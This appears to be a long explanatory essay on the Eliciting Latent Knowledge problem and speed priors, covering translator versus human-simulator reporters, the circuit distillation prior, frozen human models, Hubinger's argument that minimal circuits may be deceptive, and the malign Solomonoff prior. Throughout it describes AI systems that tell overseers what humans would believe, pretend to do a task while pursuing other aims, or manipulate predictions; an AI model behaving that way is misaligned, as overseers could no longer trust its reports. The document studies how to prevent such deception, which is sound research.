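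They make the argument more exact with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to how many of their neighbours are alive. The predictor tracks every cell, while people see only the number of live cells in blocks of 1,000 by 1,000. People recognise objects from these counts, such as one that moves diagonally at a steady speed. The translator has to store the pattern of cells that makes up each object, so its length grows in proportion to the size of the pattern. A pattern of a million cells may take up to a million bits to store, but the length of the person's rule for how the object moves grows much more slowly.

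The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discuss one of the 197 proposals it received after offering prizes for new ideas in early 2022. The proposal would train reporters for a series of gradually larger predictors and penalise only the changes from one reporter to the next. If adapting a translator takes 500 bits each time and switching to a simulator takes 50,000, the series continues to translate. This could fail if the predictor develops a fundamentally different way of forecasting alongside its old one. Translating the new part might take 100,000 bits at once, and simulating a person for that part would take fewer. The resulting reporter would be honest about some of the predictor's knowledge and imitate a person on the rest.

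### What a charge on time adds

A simulator has to run inference over the person's whole net to answer even one question. The translator instead looks up results that the predictor has already computed. A penalty on the reporter's running time might therefore favour the translator.

The simplest reply is that looking things up can also be slow. If the predictor has 10^13 variables and most questions depend on many of them, the translator could be slower than a simulator whose net is far smaller. In the Game of Life example, the translator has to match every cell in a pattern, so it can be slower as well as longer than the simulator.

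This reply assumes that the simulator's inference stays manageable. Exact inference is often infeasible in a realistic net, so a simulator has to approximate it as well as it can, and its answers improve with more computation. The translator benefits from a larger predictor's inference without repeating it. Christiano and colleagues thought this was much more promising than their earlier ideas, provided the training questions were hard enough.

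An invented example shows what "hard enough" means. Suppose the translator takes 10^13 steps and the simulator takes 10^9 steps for each hypothesis about what happened in the vault. With a hundred hypotheses, the simulator takes 10^11 steps and is a hundred times faster than the translator. With a million, it takes 10^15 steps and is a hundred times slower. The two take the same number of steps at 10,000 hypotheses.

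The choice also depends on whether the penalty grows with running time or with its logarithm. Suppose the translator is 50,000 bits longer than the simulator. In the million-hypothesis case, a linear penalty favours the translator at any rate above about 5 × 10^−11 bits per step. Under S_Kt, which penalises the logarithm of running time, being a hundred times faster offsets only 6.6 bits of length, so the simulator is strongly favoured. In the hundred-hypothesis case, the simulator is both shorter and faster, so no penalty rate favours the translator.

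Making the questions harder doesn't guarantee success either. An encrypted message could be too hard for both reporters and so fail to distinguish them. Translation also has to be a better way of saving time than any possible improvement to the simulator. If 200 bits of extra code let the simulator rule out all but a thousand hypotheses on the training questions, its time falls to 10^12 steps and the prior again favors it over the translator. Hard questions with known answers are also scarce, although someone who secretly operates the vault can supply some, because they know what happened without having to infer it.

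A stricter version of the penalty also counts the part of the predictor's computation that the reporter relies on. The predictor computes the video last. Suppose a robber steals the diamond behind a fake screen that later rips. The translator can answer once the predictor has computed that the theft occurs, while the simulator also needs the later computation of whether the video will show the rip.

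Christiano and colleagues answer with the example of a more careful robber, who first tampers with the camera perfectly and then steals the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the tampering is complete, people will believe the diamond is safe, whether or not the robber goes on to steal it. A reporter could save time by stopping as soon as it can establish either that the diamond is safe or that people will think it is. It would then report that this diamond is safe even if the robber later steals it.

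### Checking answers against one another

A trainer can also compare the reporter's answers across many inputs and penalise patterns that make no sense. In one of the report's examples, the vault has a 1 per cent chance of stopping a robber and a 1 per cent chance of tampering with the camera so that everything looks fine. An action, X, looks harmless but raises the chance of tampering to 49 per cent. The predictor represents this connection, but people don't know about it, so they still put the chance at 1 per cent.

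Given X, the video shows a safe diamond about half the time. A simulator attributes about half of these videos to tampering and half to a successful defence, as a person would. It therefore reports each event about 25 per cent of the time, but almost never both. Independent events with those rates would occur together about 6 per cent of the time. The translator reports tampering 49 per cent of the time and a successful defence 1 per cent, with no such gap between how often it reports both and how often independence would predict. A penalty on the simulator's strange correlation would favour the translator.

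A simulator could hide the correlation by adjusting its answers, but it would need information about the direction in which people's probabilities were wrong. Getting this by running the predictor on many inputs would use up the time the simulator had saved. Christiano and colleagues reply that the simulator could use an intermediate model instead. If the person's net has size N, the intermediate model 2N and the predictor 10^12 × N, then a thousand runs of the intermediate model take only 2,000N of work, which is negligible beside a translation that examines the whole predictor.

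But it seems doubtful that a model only twice the size of a person's could find most of the errors that a model a trillion times larger would reveal. If an attack depends on something the intermediate model lacks, the simulator will still fail checks on that attack. A defender of the counterexample could reply that the largest errors cause the most suspicious correlations and may be the easiest to find. A simulator that corrected those could accept a small penalty for the others and still be the faster answerer. Neither side has a proof, and Christiano and colleagues say their own argument is far from conclusive.

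Many of the prize proposals failed for a related reason. Some would reward a reporter for answers that change when the predictor's internal state changes. A simulator can meet that requirement by using the state as a random seed to choose among the possible worlds that fit the video. The Alignment Research Center points out that if a simulator is much shorter and faster than the translator, a version with this trick is usually still shorter and faster than the translator. To be effective, a requirement must be one that the simulator can't meet with so little added length and running time.

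### The circuit distillation prior

A translator relies on the internal layout of one particular predictor. For example, it might report that the diamond is present whenever the predictor's variables 38 and 187 are equal, a rule that would make no sense for a predictor laid out differently. A simulator needs only the video, so it would work with many predictors. Christiano and colleagues therefore suggested penalising reporters that work with many predictors. However, a simulator could evade this penalty by storing a copy of the intended predictor, comparing it with the one it receives, and giving nonsense answers unless the two match. Storing the copy takes few bits if the predictor has a short description, as a model built from simple physical laws might.

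In 2022, Hubinger and Woolverton proposed the circuit distillation prior to repair this idea. They measured both the predictor M and a reporter f by circuit size, written c(M) and c(f), and treated each gate as one bit, although a proper prior on circuits also has to charge for wiring. A reporter that gets a training question wrong, or fails the consistency checks, gets no weight. The others get

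p*(f) = p(f) × p(M′ = M, given that f answers the training questions correctly when it reads M′)

Here p is the circuit prior, and M′ is a circuit drawn at random from it. The second factor is high if f works with few of the circuits it could read. A reporter therefore gains weight if it determines much of the predictor.

Taking logarithms turns this into a cost. Let m(f) be the size of the smallest circuit that f could read in place of M and still answer the training questions correctly. Then, approximately,

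c*(f) = c(f) + c(M) − m(f)

The total includes the reporter and whatever part of the predictor the reporter leaves undetermined. Since c(M) is the same for every reporter, only c(f) − m(f) affects the choice.

Write f+ for the direct translator and f− for the human simulator. The translator does almost none of the inference itself, so it needs the whole predictor, and m(f+) is c(M). The simulator can get the video from the training data, and it needs only the part of the predictor that models people. Call that part H and the rest R, so that c(M) = c(H) + c(R) and m(f−) = c(H). The translator wins if

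c(f+) − c(M) < c(f−) − c(H)

which rearranges to

c(f+) < c(f−) + c(R)

A plain circuit prior would require c(f+) < c(f−). The new prior therefore allows the translator to be larger by the size of the predictor's non-human part.

### How much the new prior gains

Suppose the predictor has 1,000 million gates, of which 100 million are used to model people, and the simulator has 150 million. Under the plain prior, the translator has to be smaller than 150 million gates. Under the distillation prior, the limit rises to 150 + 900 = 1,050 million gates, seven times as high.

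But Hubinger and Woolverton assume for most of their argument that the translator is larger than the predictor. The translator then has more than 1,000 million gates, and the prior selects it only if it has fewer than 1,050 million. The table shows how this range depends on the simulator, with all sizes in millions of gates.

| Size of simulator | Upper limit on translator | Width of the range above 1,000 |
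|---|---|---|
| 90 | 990 | None |
| 150 | 1,050 | 50 |
| 400 | 1,300 | 300 |
| 1,000 | 1,900 | 900 |

The width of the range is c(f−) − c(H), so a larger predictor doesn't widen it. If R grows until the predictor has 10,000 million gates and the simulator still has 150 million, the translator must have between 10,000 and 10,050 million gates. The range is wide only when the simulator is large, and only hard training questions would make it large. The distillation prior therefore depends on hard training questions, as the penalty on running time does.

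Hubinger and Woolverton make their assumption because a smaller translator would change the calculation. If the translator had 400 million gates, one could replace the predictor with a circuit that contains the human model, runs the simulator to get the answers, and translates them backwards into the format the translator expects. If translating backwards also took 400 million gates, this replacement would have 100 + 150 + 400 = 650 million gates, so the translator would no longer determine the whole predictor.

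They argue that a plain circuit prior is enough in this case. The translator reuses the predictor's inference without needing extra gates for it, while a simulator that performed as well would need about as many gates as the predictor, so the prior would select the smaller translator. This again assumes that the questions are hard. If they are easy, the simulator might stay at 150 million gates and win under the plain prior. Under the distillation prior, the translator would score 400 − 650 = −250 and the simulator 150 − 100 = 50, so the translator would win comfortably. On these numbers, the distillation prior helps most in the case that its designers set aside, and the outcome depends heavily on whether translators are larger than predictors. Alignment Research Center concentrates on cases in which they are, but nobody has measured whether translators are usually larger.

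### Simulators that check the predictor

A simulator could artificially determine more of the predictor, most simply by checking its length. The simulator stores the number of gates in M, which takes about 30 bits for a predictor with 1 billion gates, and gives nonsense answers if the circuit it reads has any other number. The smallest circuit that passes this check then has 1 billion gates. Both the approximate formula and the algorithm in the 2021 report would credit the simulator with determining the whole predictor.

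The exact formula gives a reporter almost no credit for using only the size of the circuit M. Hubinger and Woolverton count 2^c(M) circuits of the right size, so a random one is M with probability 2^−c(M), and specifying M still takes c(M) bits. They suggest padding every smaller circuit with random gates before the reporter reads it, so that length no longer carries information and the approximation is safe to use.

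Checking gates one by one doesn't help a simulator either. To check 500 million gates against a stored list, it needs 500 million more gates. The smallest circuit that passes also grows by 500 million, so the two changes cancel, and the code that compares the gates and produces the nonsense adds a little more. The same reasoning makes lookup tables less attractive when they store facts that the reporter could read from the predictor.

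It is harder to rule out a more efficient check that only R would pass but that uses fewer gates than R has. A check that inspects every gate can't be that small, but one that tests the results of a few computations might constrain gates it doesn't inspect. If R were random, no such check could exist, because a short test can't single out a long random string. But R has structure, because training selected the predictor with a simplicity prior.

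Hubinger and Woolverton also argue that the check can't have a shorter description than R. If it did, "find the smallest circuit that passes this check" would be a shorter description of R, and R was supposed to have the shortest already. A successful check would therefore need fewer gates than R but a longer description, which is unusual but possible. If the check took 200 million gates, the limit on the translator would fall from 1,050 million to 350 million. That is still more than the plain prior's 150 million, but far below the size of the predictor.

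### Computing through a frozen model of a person

One could also make the predictor depend on how a person thinks, rather than adjust the penalty on reporters. In *ELK Proposal*, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner suggests that the predictor should do part of its computation inside a frozen model of the person who labels the data. The predictor runs for a while, and an encoder writes its state into the frozen model. The frozen model does some inference, and a decoder passes the results back to the predictor, which finishes the forecast. The encoder then writes the predictor's final state into the frozen model, and a reporter reads off the answer.

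In the terms of section 4, the frozen model is a primitive and the encoder is an adapter. Training adjusts everything except the frozen model. Turner hopes that an honest translation will be the best adapter, because a person reasons more usefully about a situation when the description is accurate. The reporter's job would also be easier, because it would only have to find the right variables in a net of fixed size. Its penalty for length or running time therefore wouldn't increase as the predictor grew, but the encoder would have to do the hard part of the translation.

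Several bad encoders seem to lose under this scheme. An encoder that simulates a person and then writes the person's conclusions into the net has already done the work, so the frozen model's running time is wasted. Another encoder could translate faithfully in the middle of the computation and simulate a person only at the end. Turner therefore randomizes the length and timing of the hand-offs to hide whether a question comes next. He also varies how many steps the frozen model runs before the reporter reads it, so a planted belief that broke down under further computation would produce wrong answers.

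Hubinger found an encoder that these measures do not rule out. It computes what some additional, imaginary cameras would show and gives the frozen model their video. The video is accurate, shows the person what happened in every training case, and helps prediction about as much as a direct translation would. But a plan outside the training data could defeat the imaginary cameras too, for instance with a fake diamond that looks right from every angle. The predictor's state would distinguish the fake from the real diamond, but the frozen model would detect a diamond and the reporter would answer that it was safe. Turner accepts this as a definite counterexample.

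A commenter raised a broader objection, that training might use the frozen model as a "reservoir". In reservoir computing, engineers leave a complicated network untrained and train only the layer that reads its responses. The network's own variables don't need to mean anything. The Alignment Research Center gives an example in its reply to similar proposals. Suppose the predictor needs the result of some computation C. The encoder could describe a room with a computer running C, whose output affects what happens next. The frozen model would then spend its time computing C. This could be close to the best possible use of the model's time, even though the room it modeled would have almost nothing to do with the real vault.

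The three tests of reuse distinguish these failures. The architecture guarantees a call to the frozen model, though the decoder can ignore the result. The invented computer fails the test of inputs, because people have reason to trust a person's judgement of honestly described scenes, but not of scenes designed to extract arithmetic. It also fails the test of outputs, because the decoder uses a belief about a room as an intermediate result in an unrelated calculation. The imaginary cameras are harder to detect, because that encoder passes all three tests on every training case. The frozen model receives accurate video of a kind that people understand, and the decoder can use its conclusions for what they mean. The encoder fails only when a plan fools the cameras.

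Turner is 90 per cent confident that every simple design of this kind has counterexamples. He does see a practical advantage in the scheme, which is that it needn't slow the predictor's forecasts. After training, the predictor could do all its own computing and use the encoder only to answer questions. But an encoder that had learned imaginary cameras would still show them.

### What trained models do when they describe other models

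Recent experiments on language models are relevant to which kind of reporter training finds, although they don't impose the priors discussed here. *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* helps connect them to the problem by treating the human simulator as one example of a reporter that reasons for itself instead of reading the predictor. Such a reporter may have no model of a person, but it still won't be able to answer questions harder than the ones it learned from.

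*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) tests for this kind of independent reasoning in methods that use one language model to describe the internal activity of another. It compares their results with how well the describing model does from the other model's input text alone. On some of the tasks that researchers had used to evaluate these methods, access to the activity seemed to add nothing, so good scores on those tasks can't show that a reporter reads the other model's knowledge.

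Training can also produce explanations that depend on internal access. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) trained five models to describe features inside Llama-3.1-8B. The five included Llama-3.1-8B itself and a related model with 70 billion parameters. The trained models could describe features they had not seen in training, which the paper attributes to privileged access, a model's closer connection to its own internals.

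The two results are compatible because the tasks differ. A question about a feature concerns the model's internals, so the input text may not contain the answer, whereas it does answer many questions about what the text says. The vault's training questions are more like those about what a text says, because people can label a case only if the video and the actions reveal what happened. On such questions, a reporter that works out the answer itself can do as well as one that reads it from the predictor.

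*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tries to overcome the limits of any one labeller. It trains a language model on judgements made under weak to strong oversight, and tells the model which level applies. At deployment, a user can ask for the judgement of an ideal evaluator. This relies on the model having relevant knowledge that it doesn't yet express. In support, the paper cites evidence that language models can partly estimate whether their own answers are correct.

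The Alignment Research Center objected to a similar idea in 2022. A model trained on labels from oversight levels 1 to 10 could learn how each level produces its labels, including its mistakes. If asked for level 1,000, it might imitate a better evaluator who can still be fooled, or behave arbitrarily because no training label came from that level. One could test part of this by training on levels 1 to 8, then comparing the model's answers for levels 9 and 10 with those of the evaluators at those levels. The comparison would not cover cases that even the best available evaluator misunderstands.

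## If the whole program is minimal, are its parts minimal too?

The priors described so far penalize a program as a whole. A low total penalty doesn't guarantee that each part is as small or as fast as it could be, or that the parts do only what the task requires.

In *Open question*, Christiano (2018) asked whether the smallest Boolean circuit that solves a problem could be a "daemon", an agent that solves the problem only because doing so serves its own aims. He imagined someone choosing an algorithm for its good past predictions. The algorithm might have worked out that only good predictors get chosen, and might stop predicting well once conditions changed.

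Christiano was fairly convinced that daemons are a real problem for Solomonoff's prior, which sets no limit on computation, but he suspected that the smallest circuit would not be one. If an agent reasons its way to the conclusion that it should predict well, a smaller circuit could have that conclusion built in and leave out the reasoning. There were two obstacles to a proof. First, nobody had a precise definition of a daemon. Defining one as a circuit that optimises more than the task requires fails, for example, when the task is to predict a skilled agent whose actions include some random noise. The smallest circuit that is accurate enough will leave out the noise, so its output will serve the agent's aims better than the noisy behaviour it predicts. Second, the natural proof would turn any daemon into a smaller circuit that still solves the problem, and no efficient procedure can do this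 if cryptography has scrambled the daemon's computation.

### Four gates where two would do

Parts of a minimal circuit can be larger than necessary even when no agent is involved. Suppose a circuit receives four bits, a, b, c and d, and has five outputs, which indicate whether the number of ones is odd among all four bits and among each group of three. Three XOR gates in a chain combine a with b, then add c, then add d, which gives the answers for {a, b, c} and for all four bits. A fourth gate combines the four-bit answer with a, which cancels a and gives the answer for {b, c, d}. Two more gates do the same for b and c, so the total is six.

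The circuit needs at least six gates, because each of the five outputs needs its own gate and the first gate can't be an output, since it can depend on only two bits. The answer for {b, c, d} needs only two gates by itself, but in this circuit it depends on four. Every six-gate circuit has some outputs that depend on more gates than they need, because only one gate is left for combining a pair of inputs, and any pair belongs to just two of the four groups. Building the five outputs separately would make each of them minimal, but would take 11 gates.

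A penalty on depth constrains the parts even less. If one sub-task needs 100 gates in sequence and another needs five, the circuit must be at least 100 gates deep. The part for the easy sub-task can then be 20 times as deep as necessary, and any width, without increasing the penalty.

### An argument about circuits that search

Hubinger (2019), in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, answered Christiano's question with an argument about inner search, a search over algorithms that a program runs while doing its task. It goes as follows:

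1. Take a set of tasks, such as classifying an image according to labelled examples that come with it, and set a required average score.
2. Assume that the smallest circuit to reach this score searches for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, and then runs it.
3. Assume that on at least one of the tasks, the search settles on a policy that behaves deceptively in some situation.
4. Merge the tasks into one. Each run draws one of the original tasks at random, with equal chances, and stays within it, with the same actions and rewards as before.
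5. A circuit's expected score on the merged task equals its average score on the original ones. The same circuits therefore reach the required score, and the smallest is still the one from step 2. On runs that draw the task from step 3, it finds and runs the deceptive policy.

If both assumptions hold, there is a single task whose smallest circuit behaves deceptively. A commenter pointed out that steps 4 and 5 don't depend on what "deceptive" means or on whether the circuit searches, so they would work for any other property. Hubinger agreed but replied that the search is what makes the assumptions plausible.

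Hubinger's reason is that the fastest search over algorithms does not return the fastest algorithm. Someone late for a train takes the first route that seems quick enough, because comparing every route would take more time than it saved. A penalty on the size of the whole circuit also counts the gates that do the searching, so it favours a search that soon accepts an adequate policy. He expects such a search to find policies that are easy to reach, which tend to be simple, and he thinks the simplest policies for complex tasks are likely to be deceptive.

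The main objection was to the assumption in step 2. Another commenter argued that if the smallest circuit contains no unnecessary computation, it should already contain the right policies, perhaps with some tests to choose between them. Hubinger replied that storing policies takes more gates as the number of tasks grows, while a learning procedure doesn't need more. For instance, 40 examples with yes-or-no labels can be labelled in about a trillion ways, far too many to store a policy for each. The commenter accepted that a table of policies would be larger than a search, but still expected a combination of good heuristics to be smaller.

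This objection has some force, because a circuit can learn from examples without trying out policies. For instance, it can give a new image the label of the most similar example, or fit a straight line with a formula. Hubinger's example is finding the minimum of an arbitrary convex (bowl-shaped) function, where he doubts that anything beats gradient descent. But in that case gradient descent searches over numbers, not over algorithms. The argument needs a set of tasks on which trying out policies takes fewer gates than any direct method, and Hubinger makes it plausible that such tasks exist but doesn't prove it. He also concludes only that minimal circuits are unsafe if fast training procedures are unsafe. He warns that the argument doesn't carry over straightforwardly to real machine learning, and he leaves open whether a penalty on computation could be part of a solution.

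### What an inner search costs

Hubinger called the missing property "forwarding". A prior forwards if the program it selects applies the same prior in its own inner search. James Lucassen spent the summer of 2022 looking for such a prior, and *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* reviews his attempts. He broke the running time of an inner search down as

n(m + f + l) + f*

Here n is the number of candidate programs the search tries, m is the time to generate one, f is the time to run it on test cases, and l is the time to score the results. The last term, f*, is the time to run the chosen program on the actual input.

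If n = 1,000, m = 10 steps, f = 100, l = 5 and f* = 100, the total is 1,000 × 115 + 100 = 115,100 steps, and the chosen program accounts for less than 0.1% of them. Choosing a program that is twice as fast saves 50 steps, or 100 if its trial run also takes half as long, while trying one fewer candidate saves 115. Under a charge on total time, it is therefore not worth examining even one more candidate to double the speed of the program the search returns.

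The charge favours searches whose candidates are fast on average, since halving f saves 50,000 steps. But the winning program can still be slow. A program that takes 1,000 steps instead of 100 adds 900 steps to its trial and 900 to the final run, and a search that finds it 16 candidates sooner still has the lower total.

These figures assume that the circuit searches again for each input. If it searched once and then ran the chosen program on 1,000 inputs, doubling that program's speed would save 50,000 steps, enough to try 434 more candidates. The penalty on the whole circuit therefore controls the chosen program much better when the circuit uses that program many times.

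### Searches that interleave programs

Lucassen first looked for a prior under which the best search uses that same prior to choose among its candidates. Fast searches tend to find simple programs, and simple searches tend to find fast ones. A search that runs programs one after another gets stuck at the first one that never stops, unless it stores a list of those to skip. Dovetailing takes less code than storing such a list. The search runs one program for a step, then adds a second and runs both for a step, and so on. Somewhere between pure speed and pure simplicity, there might be a fixed point, which would be the prior Lucassen was looking for.

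Suppose each round adds a new programs, in order of length, and then runs every program started so far for b steps. A program of L bits is at about position 2^L in the order, so if it takes t steps it finishes at about round

2^L/a + t/b

The search accepts the first program that finishes and passes its test. Suppose two programs pass, X with 10 bits and 5,000 steps, and Y with 12 bits and 100 steps. If a and b are both 1, X would finish at about round 6,000 and Y at about round 4,200, so the search returns Y. If a stays at 1 and b is 10, X would finish at about round 1,500 and Y at about round 4,100, so the search returns X. The ratio a/b sets how the search trades program length against running time.

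A fixed point would require the outer prior to select a search with the matching ratio, and Lucassen found no reason to expect this. The description length of the search depends erratically on the ratio, because the description includes the ratio's two whole numbers. By his measure, 1/2 takes about one bit to write and 50/99 takes about 12, although the two searches behave almost identically.

The ratio a/b that minimizes the search's running time can also jump. The total work is roughly ab/2 times the square of the number of rounds, and it is smallest when a/b equals 2^L/t for the program that the search will find. The fastest ratio therefore depends on where the acceptable programs are. If Y took 1,250 steps instead of 100, the fastest search for Y and the fastest search for X would take equally long, at ratios of about 3.3 and 0.2 respectively. A one-step change in Y's running time would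 then determine which ratio is fastest. Standard theorems that guarantee fixed points generally require a continuous map, so they don't apply here.

Dovetailing may also be the wrong model. It uses no information about the task, and a heavy penalty on running time would favour searches that do.

### Circuits forced to be trees

Lucassen's second idea was to forbid sharing by letting each gate's output go to only one place. The circuit can still copy its original inputs freely, but each of its outputs has a separate tree of gates. If one tree is larger than its sub-task requires, a smaller one can replace it without affecting the others, and the whole circuit shrinks. The smallest circuit of this kind therefore has a minimal tree for every sub-task.

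Under the tree rule, a circuit must compute the same thing again whenever it needs it twice. This raises the total from 6 gates to 11 in the example with four bits, and from 14 to 55 in the same task with eight bits and groups of seven. Even the standard circuit for adding two bits and a carry sends one gate's output to two places. Lucassen compares the rule to writing a program without variables. A computer could still run such a program efficiently by storing repeated results, as long as the prior still penalized the program as if it had computed each one again.

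He also worries that the rule would prevent generalisation. It adds a separate penalty for each hypothesis a circuit evaluates before picking the one that fits, so it favours circuits that consider only a few. Whether the rule would prevent generalisation is an open question.

The tree rule creates a more basic problem for anyone who wants programs to reuse trusted components, because it makes each part minimal by forbidding any result to be used twice. If two places in a circuit need the result of a verified sub-circuit, the circuit has to contain two copies of it. Two improvised shortcuts, each smaller than the sub-circuit, can then be chosen instead, as can happen in a network that has to store a component at two depths (section 7). A designer could set a separate penalty for the sub-circuit, as in section 4, but the tree rule itself removes the saving in size that would otherwise favour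 reuse.

### A discount on evaluation

Another approach keeps sharing but reduces the penalty on some of the running time. The model gets access to a box that takes a candidate program, runs it on a large training set chosen by the designers, and returns only the combined error. The prior penalizes time spent in the box at a fraction of the normal rate, so f and l shrink while f* stays the same. Returning a single number is meant to stop the model from using the box to compute its actual answer. This table applies different penalty reductions to the example.

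| Charge for evaluation | Total | Share from the chosen program | Saved by halving f* | Saved by trying one candidate fewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In full | 115,100 | 0.09% | 50 | 115 |
| One tenth | 20,600 | 0.5% | 50 | 20.5 |
| Nothing | 10,100 | 1% | 50 | 10 |

If evaluating candidates takes no time, it is worth trying up to five more of them to double the chosen program's speed, but generating candidates still takes 99 per cent of the total running time. The chosen program would take most of that time only if generating a candidate took less than a tenth of a step.

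Leaving evaluation time out of the penalty may even make matters worse. When evaluation time counts in full, slow candidates at least increase the penalty on the search. Without it, the remaining penalty favours programs that are quick to generate, which are probably simple ones.

Lucassen proposed multiplying the penalty on computation inside the box by a fraction at every level of nesting, which keeps the relative penalties inside the box the same as outside. Removing the penalty entirely would let a candidate run its own inner search without any penalty. But if the fraction is one tenth, a search three boxes deep is penalized at only a thousandth of the normal rate. The model might also encode unrelated computation as candidates so that it gets the reduced penalty, which is the problem section 4 describes with primitives that are penalized too little. And when a task doesn't come divided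 into sub-tasks, it is unclear who would supply suitable training sets for the box.

### Declaring the search

The last of the four attempts would penalize only the running time of the program that gives the answer. The model has two outputs. If the first is 0, the second is the answer. If the first is 1, the second is a new program, whose outputs are read the same way, and so on until a program gives an answer. The prior penalizes every program in this chain for the running time of the last one.

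In the example, declaring the search would cut the charge from 115,100 steps to 100, which strongly favors models that declare it. Doubling the speed of the final program would then halve the charge. People could also inspect the code at every level, even if they found it hard to read.

The scheme fails at specifying what the model should see when it writes the new program. Suppose the task is to factor a large number. A model that sees the number can factor it first and then write a program that just prints the factors. That program is extremely fast, and the prior doesn't penalize the time the model spent factoring. If the model sees nothing about the task, it can't fit the program to the task, which was the point of searching. For some tasks there is a possible compromise, such as showing the model the labelled examples but not the image to be classified. Lucassen found no general rule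 for deciding which parts of the input to show.

Leaving the upper levels unpenalized also puts no limit on their length or running time, or on the reasoning they do. A small penalty on those levels would limit this, but it would also favour searches that consider a narrow range of programs, which might not include the fast ones. Lucassen thinks this might be an easier problem than making the upper levels prefer fast programs, because they would only need to avoid excluding them, and the penalty on the last level would then favour the fast ones.

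A comment on Christiano's question suggests relying instead on the person who evaluates the model's answers. Suppose designers have a safe way to search for programs, based on penalising computation. If a model makes a forecast with a program it found by an unsafe search, an evaluator who understands the difference should expect a safely found program to forecast better. Training on the evaluator's judgements would then favour safe searches inside the model too. The evaluator would need to know how the model reached its forecast, and it is unclear whether the approach would work at every level.

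Even if a prior that made the whole program minimal also made every part minimal, training would still have to find the program that the prior ranks highest. *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* points out that an efficient method for finding the smallest circuit for any problem would break private-key cryptography. If such cryptography is secure, training can in general get close to the minimum at best, so a part that adds only a few gates might remain.

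### Simplicity priors may not forward either

In *Musings on the Speed Prior*, Hubinger replies to his own objection that the problem may not be specific to speed. The simplest search algorithm needn't use the same measure of simplicity as the prior that selected it.

For example, a simplicity prior favours the 10-bit program X over the 12-bit program Y by 4 to 1, but the simplest interleaved search, with a and b both equal to 1, returns Y because Y finishes sooner. The search would need more code to return X, either for a different ratio or for some other addition. The prior penalises the length of the search's code but not the length of its result, so it has no direct influence on which program the search returns.

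The reply shows that both kinds of prior have the gap, but the consequences may differ. People who hope that a speed prior will prevent deception want to avoid the programs a simplicity prior might select. They lose that benefit if the speed prior's inner searches drift towards simplicity. If a simplicity prior's inner searches drift towards speed, they might see that as an improvement.

The gap also limits how much a designer gains by giving a trusted component a short code. That code is short in the outer program's language, but an inner search may write its candidates in a different one. Suppose calling a verified routine takes 8 bits in the outer language, but the inner language has no name for it and defining it there takes 500 bits. A search that tries candidates in order of length will then almost certainly find an unverified substitute first. The outer program may even call the verified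 routine itself while running a candidate that doesn't use it. This mismatch is less likely if programs can easily run code written in the outer language. Reusing that language would then take fewer bits than defining a new one, and the candidates could also call the routine by its short code.

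## Does a charge on time rule out programs that only pretend to do the task?

A program can fit the data by giving the right answers only while they serve some other purpose. Until its behaviour changes, the data provide no evidence against it, so only the prior can make it less likely. Pretending usually takes extra computation, so several researchers have hoped that a penalty on running time would rule such programs out. They have considered this for trained neural networks and for the Solomonoff prior, where the pretenders are the inhabitants of simulated worlds.

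### Programs that contain a world

In 2016, Christiano argued that programs simulating whole worlds could dominate the Solomonoff prior when people use it for important decisions. The argument goes as follows:

1. A short program can simulate a universe with simple laws. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, which restates the argument, estimates that the Game of Life, a starting pattern and a rule for reading out one cell might take about 16 bytes in total.
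2. The prior ignores running time, so the simulation can run until intelligent life evolves and works out the laws of its universe.
3. The inhabitants realise that other civilisations may use a simplicity prior to make decisions, and that this prior includes the program containing their own universe.
4. They work out which places in their universe such a program would probably read, and write accurate predictions of someone else's data there. Once their program has enough weight, they change a prediction that matters.

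One objection is that a program that predicts correctly and then switches must be longer than one that never switches. The essay replies that the inhabitants decide to switch by their own reasoning, so the program contains no instruction to switch and the decision adds nothing to its length.

An honest program for a camera's data also takes many bits, because it has to specify where in the universe the camera is. The inhabitants have an advantage here, since they can ignore most data and concentrate on data that someone will feed into a version of the prior that favours them, to make an important decision. The essay's guess is that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses such a version, and that one decision in 1,000 is important. Concentrating on these cases would gain the inhabitants a factor of 10^9 to 10^12, or about 30 to 40 bits.

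### Can the inhabitants control the output?

The AI researcher Michael Cohen objected that the inhabitants can't know what their universe's program prints. In the exchange published with *response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, he considers a machine with ten internal states that reads three binary tapes. There are 80 combinations of state and symbols, and in each one the machine may print 0, 1 or nothing. Even inhabitants who knew all the other rules would face 3^80 possible sets of printing rules, or about 127 bits of uncertainty. Intelligence doesn't help them work out the printing rules, because nothing they observe depends on those rules.

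Christiano replied that none of those 3^80 sets reads out a camera. A program that prints a camera's data needs many extra states to find the camera and decode its signal, so the comparison should be among all the ways of adding such states. Some would read the most energetic events in the universe, and an advanced civilisation could control many such channels at once. Christiano thinks the added states are much more likely to read a channel of this kind than one particular camera. If the probability that a civilisation made the attempt were only 1 per cent, the penalty would be about seven bits.

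Cohen answered that this story replaces sensible behaviour with a coin toss at each step. The bits add up until the inhabitants' reasoning explains little of what they do. Christiano's reply addresses the point about ignorance, because the honest program is also penalized for its read-out. But his conclusion depends on the relative weights of two sets of programs, which nobody has calculated.

*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* partly withdraws another sceptic's earlier objection that if the prior gives serious weight to simulations, people should too, so there is no attack. One reason is that Solomonoff induction has no built-in assumption that a predictor is computing it. The people who run the predictor know that one is, so they needn't assign the same probabilities as the prior.

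### What a time charge does to a simulated world

The essay suggests that a speed prior might help, because a simulation must run for a very long time before its inhabitants can predict anything. How much it helps depends on the penalty on running time. Suppose an honest predictor takes 10^15 steps, and a program that simulates a world is 40 bits shorter. The table shows how long the simulation can run before the honest predictor outranks it.

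| Prior | Simulation's lead from length, in bits | Longest run at which it still wins, in steps |
|---|---|---|
| Solomonoff's | 40 | No limit |
| Schmidhuber's | 80 | About 10^39 |
| S_Kt | 40 | About 10^27 |
| Linear, at 10^−12 bits per step | 40 | About 1.04 × 10^15 |

If the simulation takes 10^120 steps, S_Kt charges it about 349 bits more for time than the honest predictor, which leaves it 309 bits behind overall. It is 269 bits behind under Schmidhuber's prior and about 10^108 bits behind under the linear charge. A logarithmic charge is therefore enough to rank a slow universe below the honest predictor, but the essay warns that a universe with very fast inhabitants might still dominate.

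A fixed deficit can also disappear as data accumulate. If the inhabitants predict better than the honest program by a thousandth of a bit per observation, they make up 309 bits in 309,000 observations. A linear charge summed over the data could prevent this but would also penalise honest programs that are slow and accurate.

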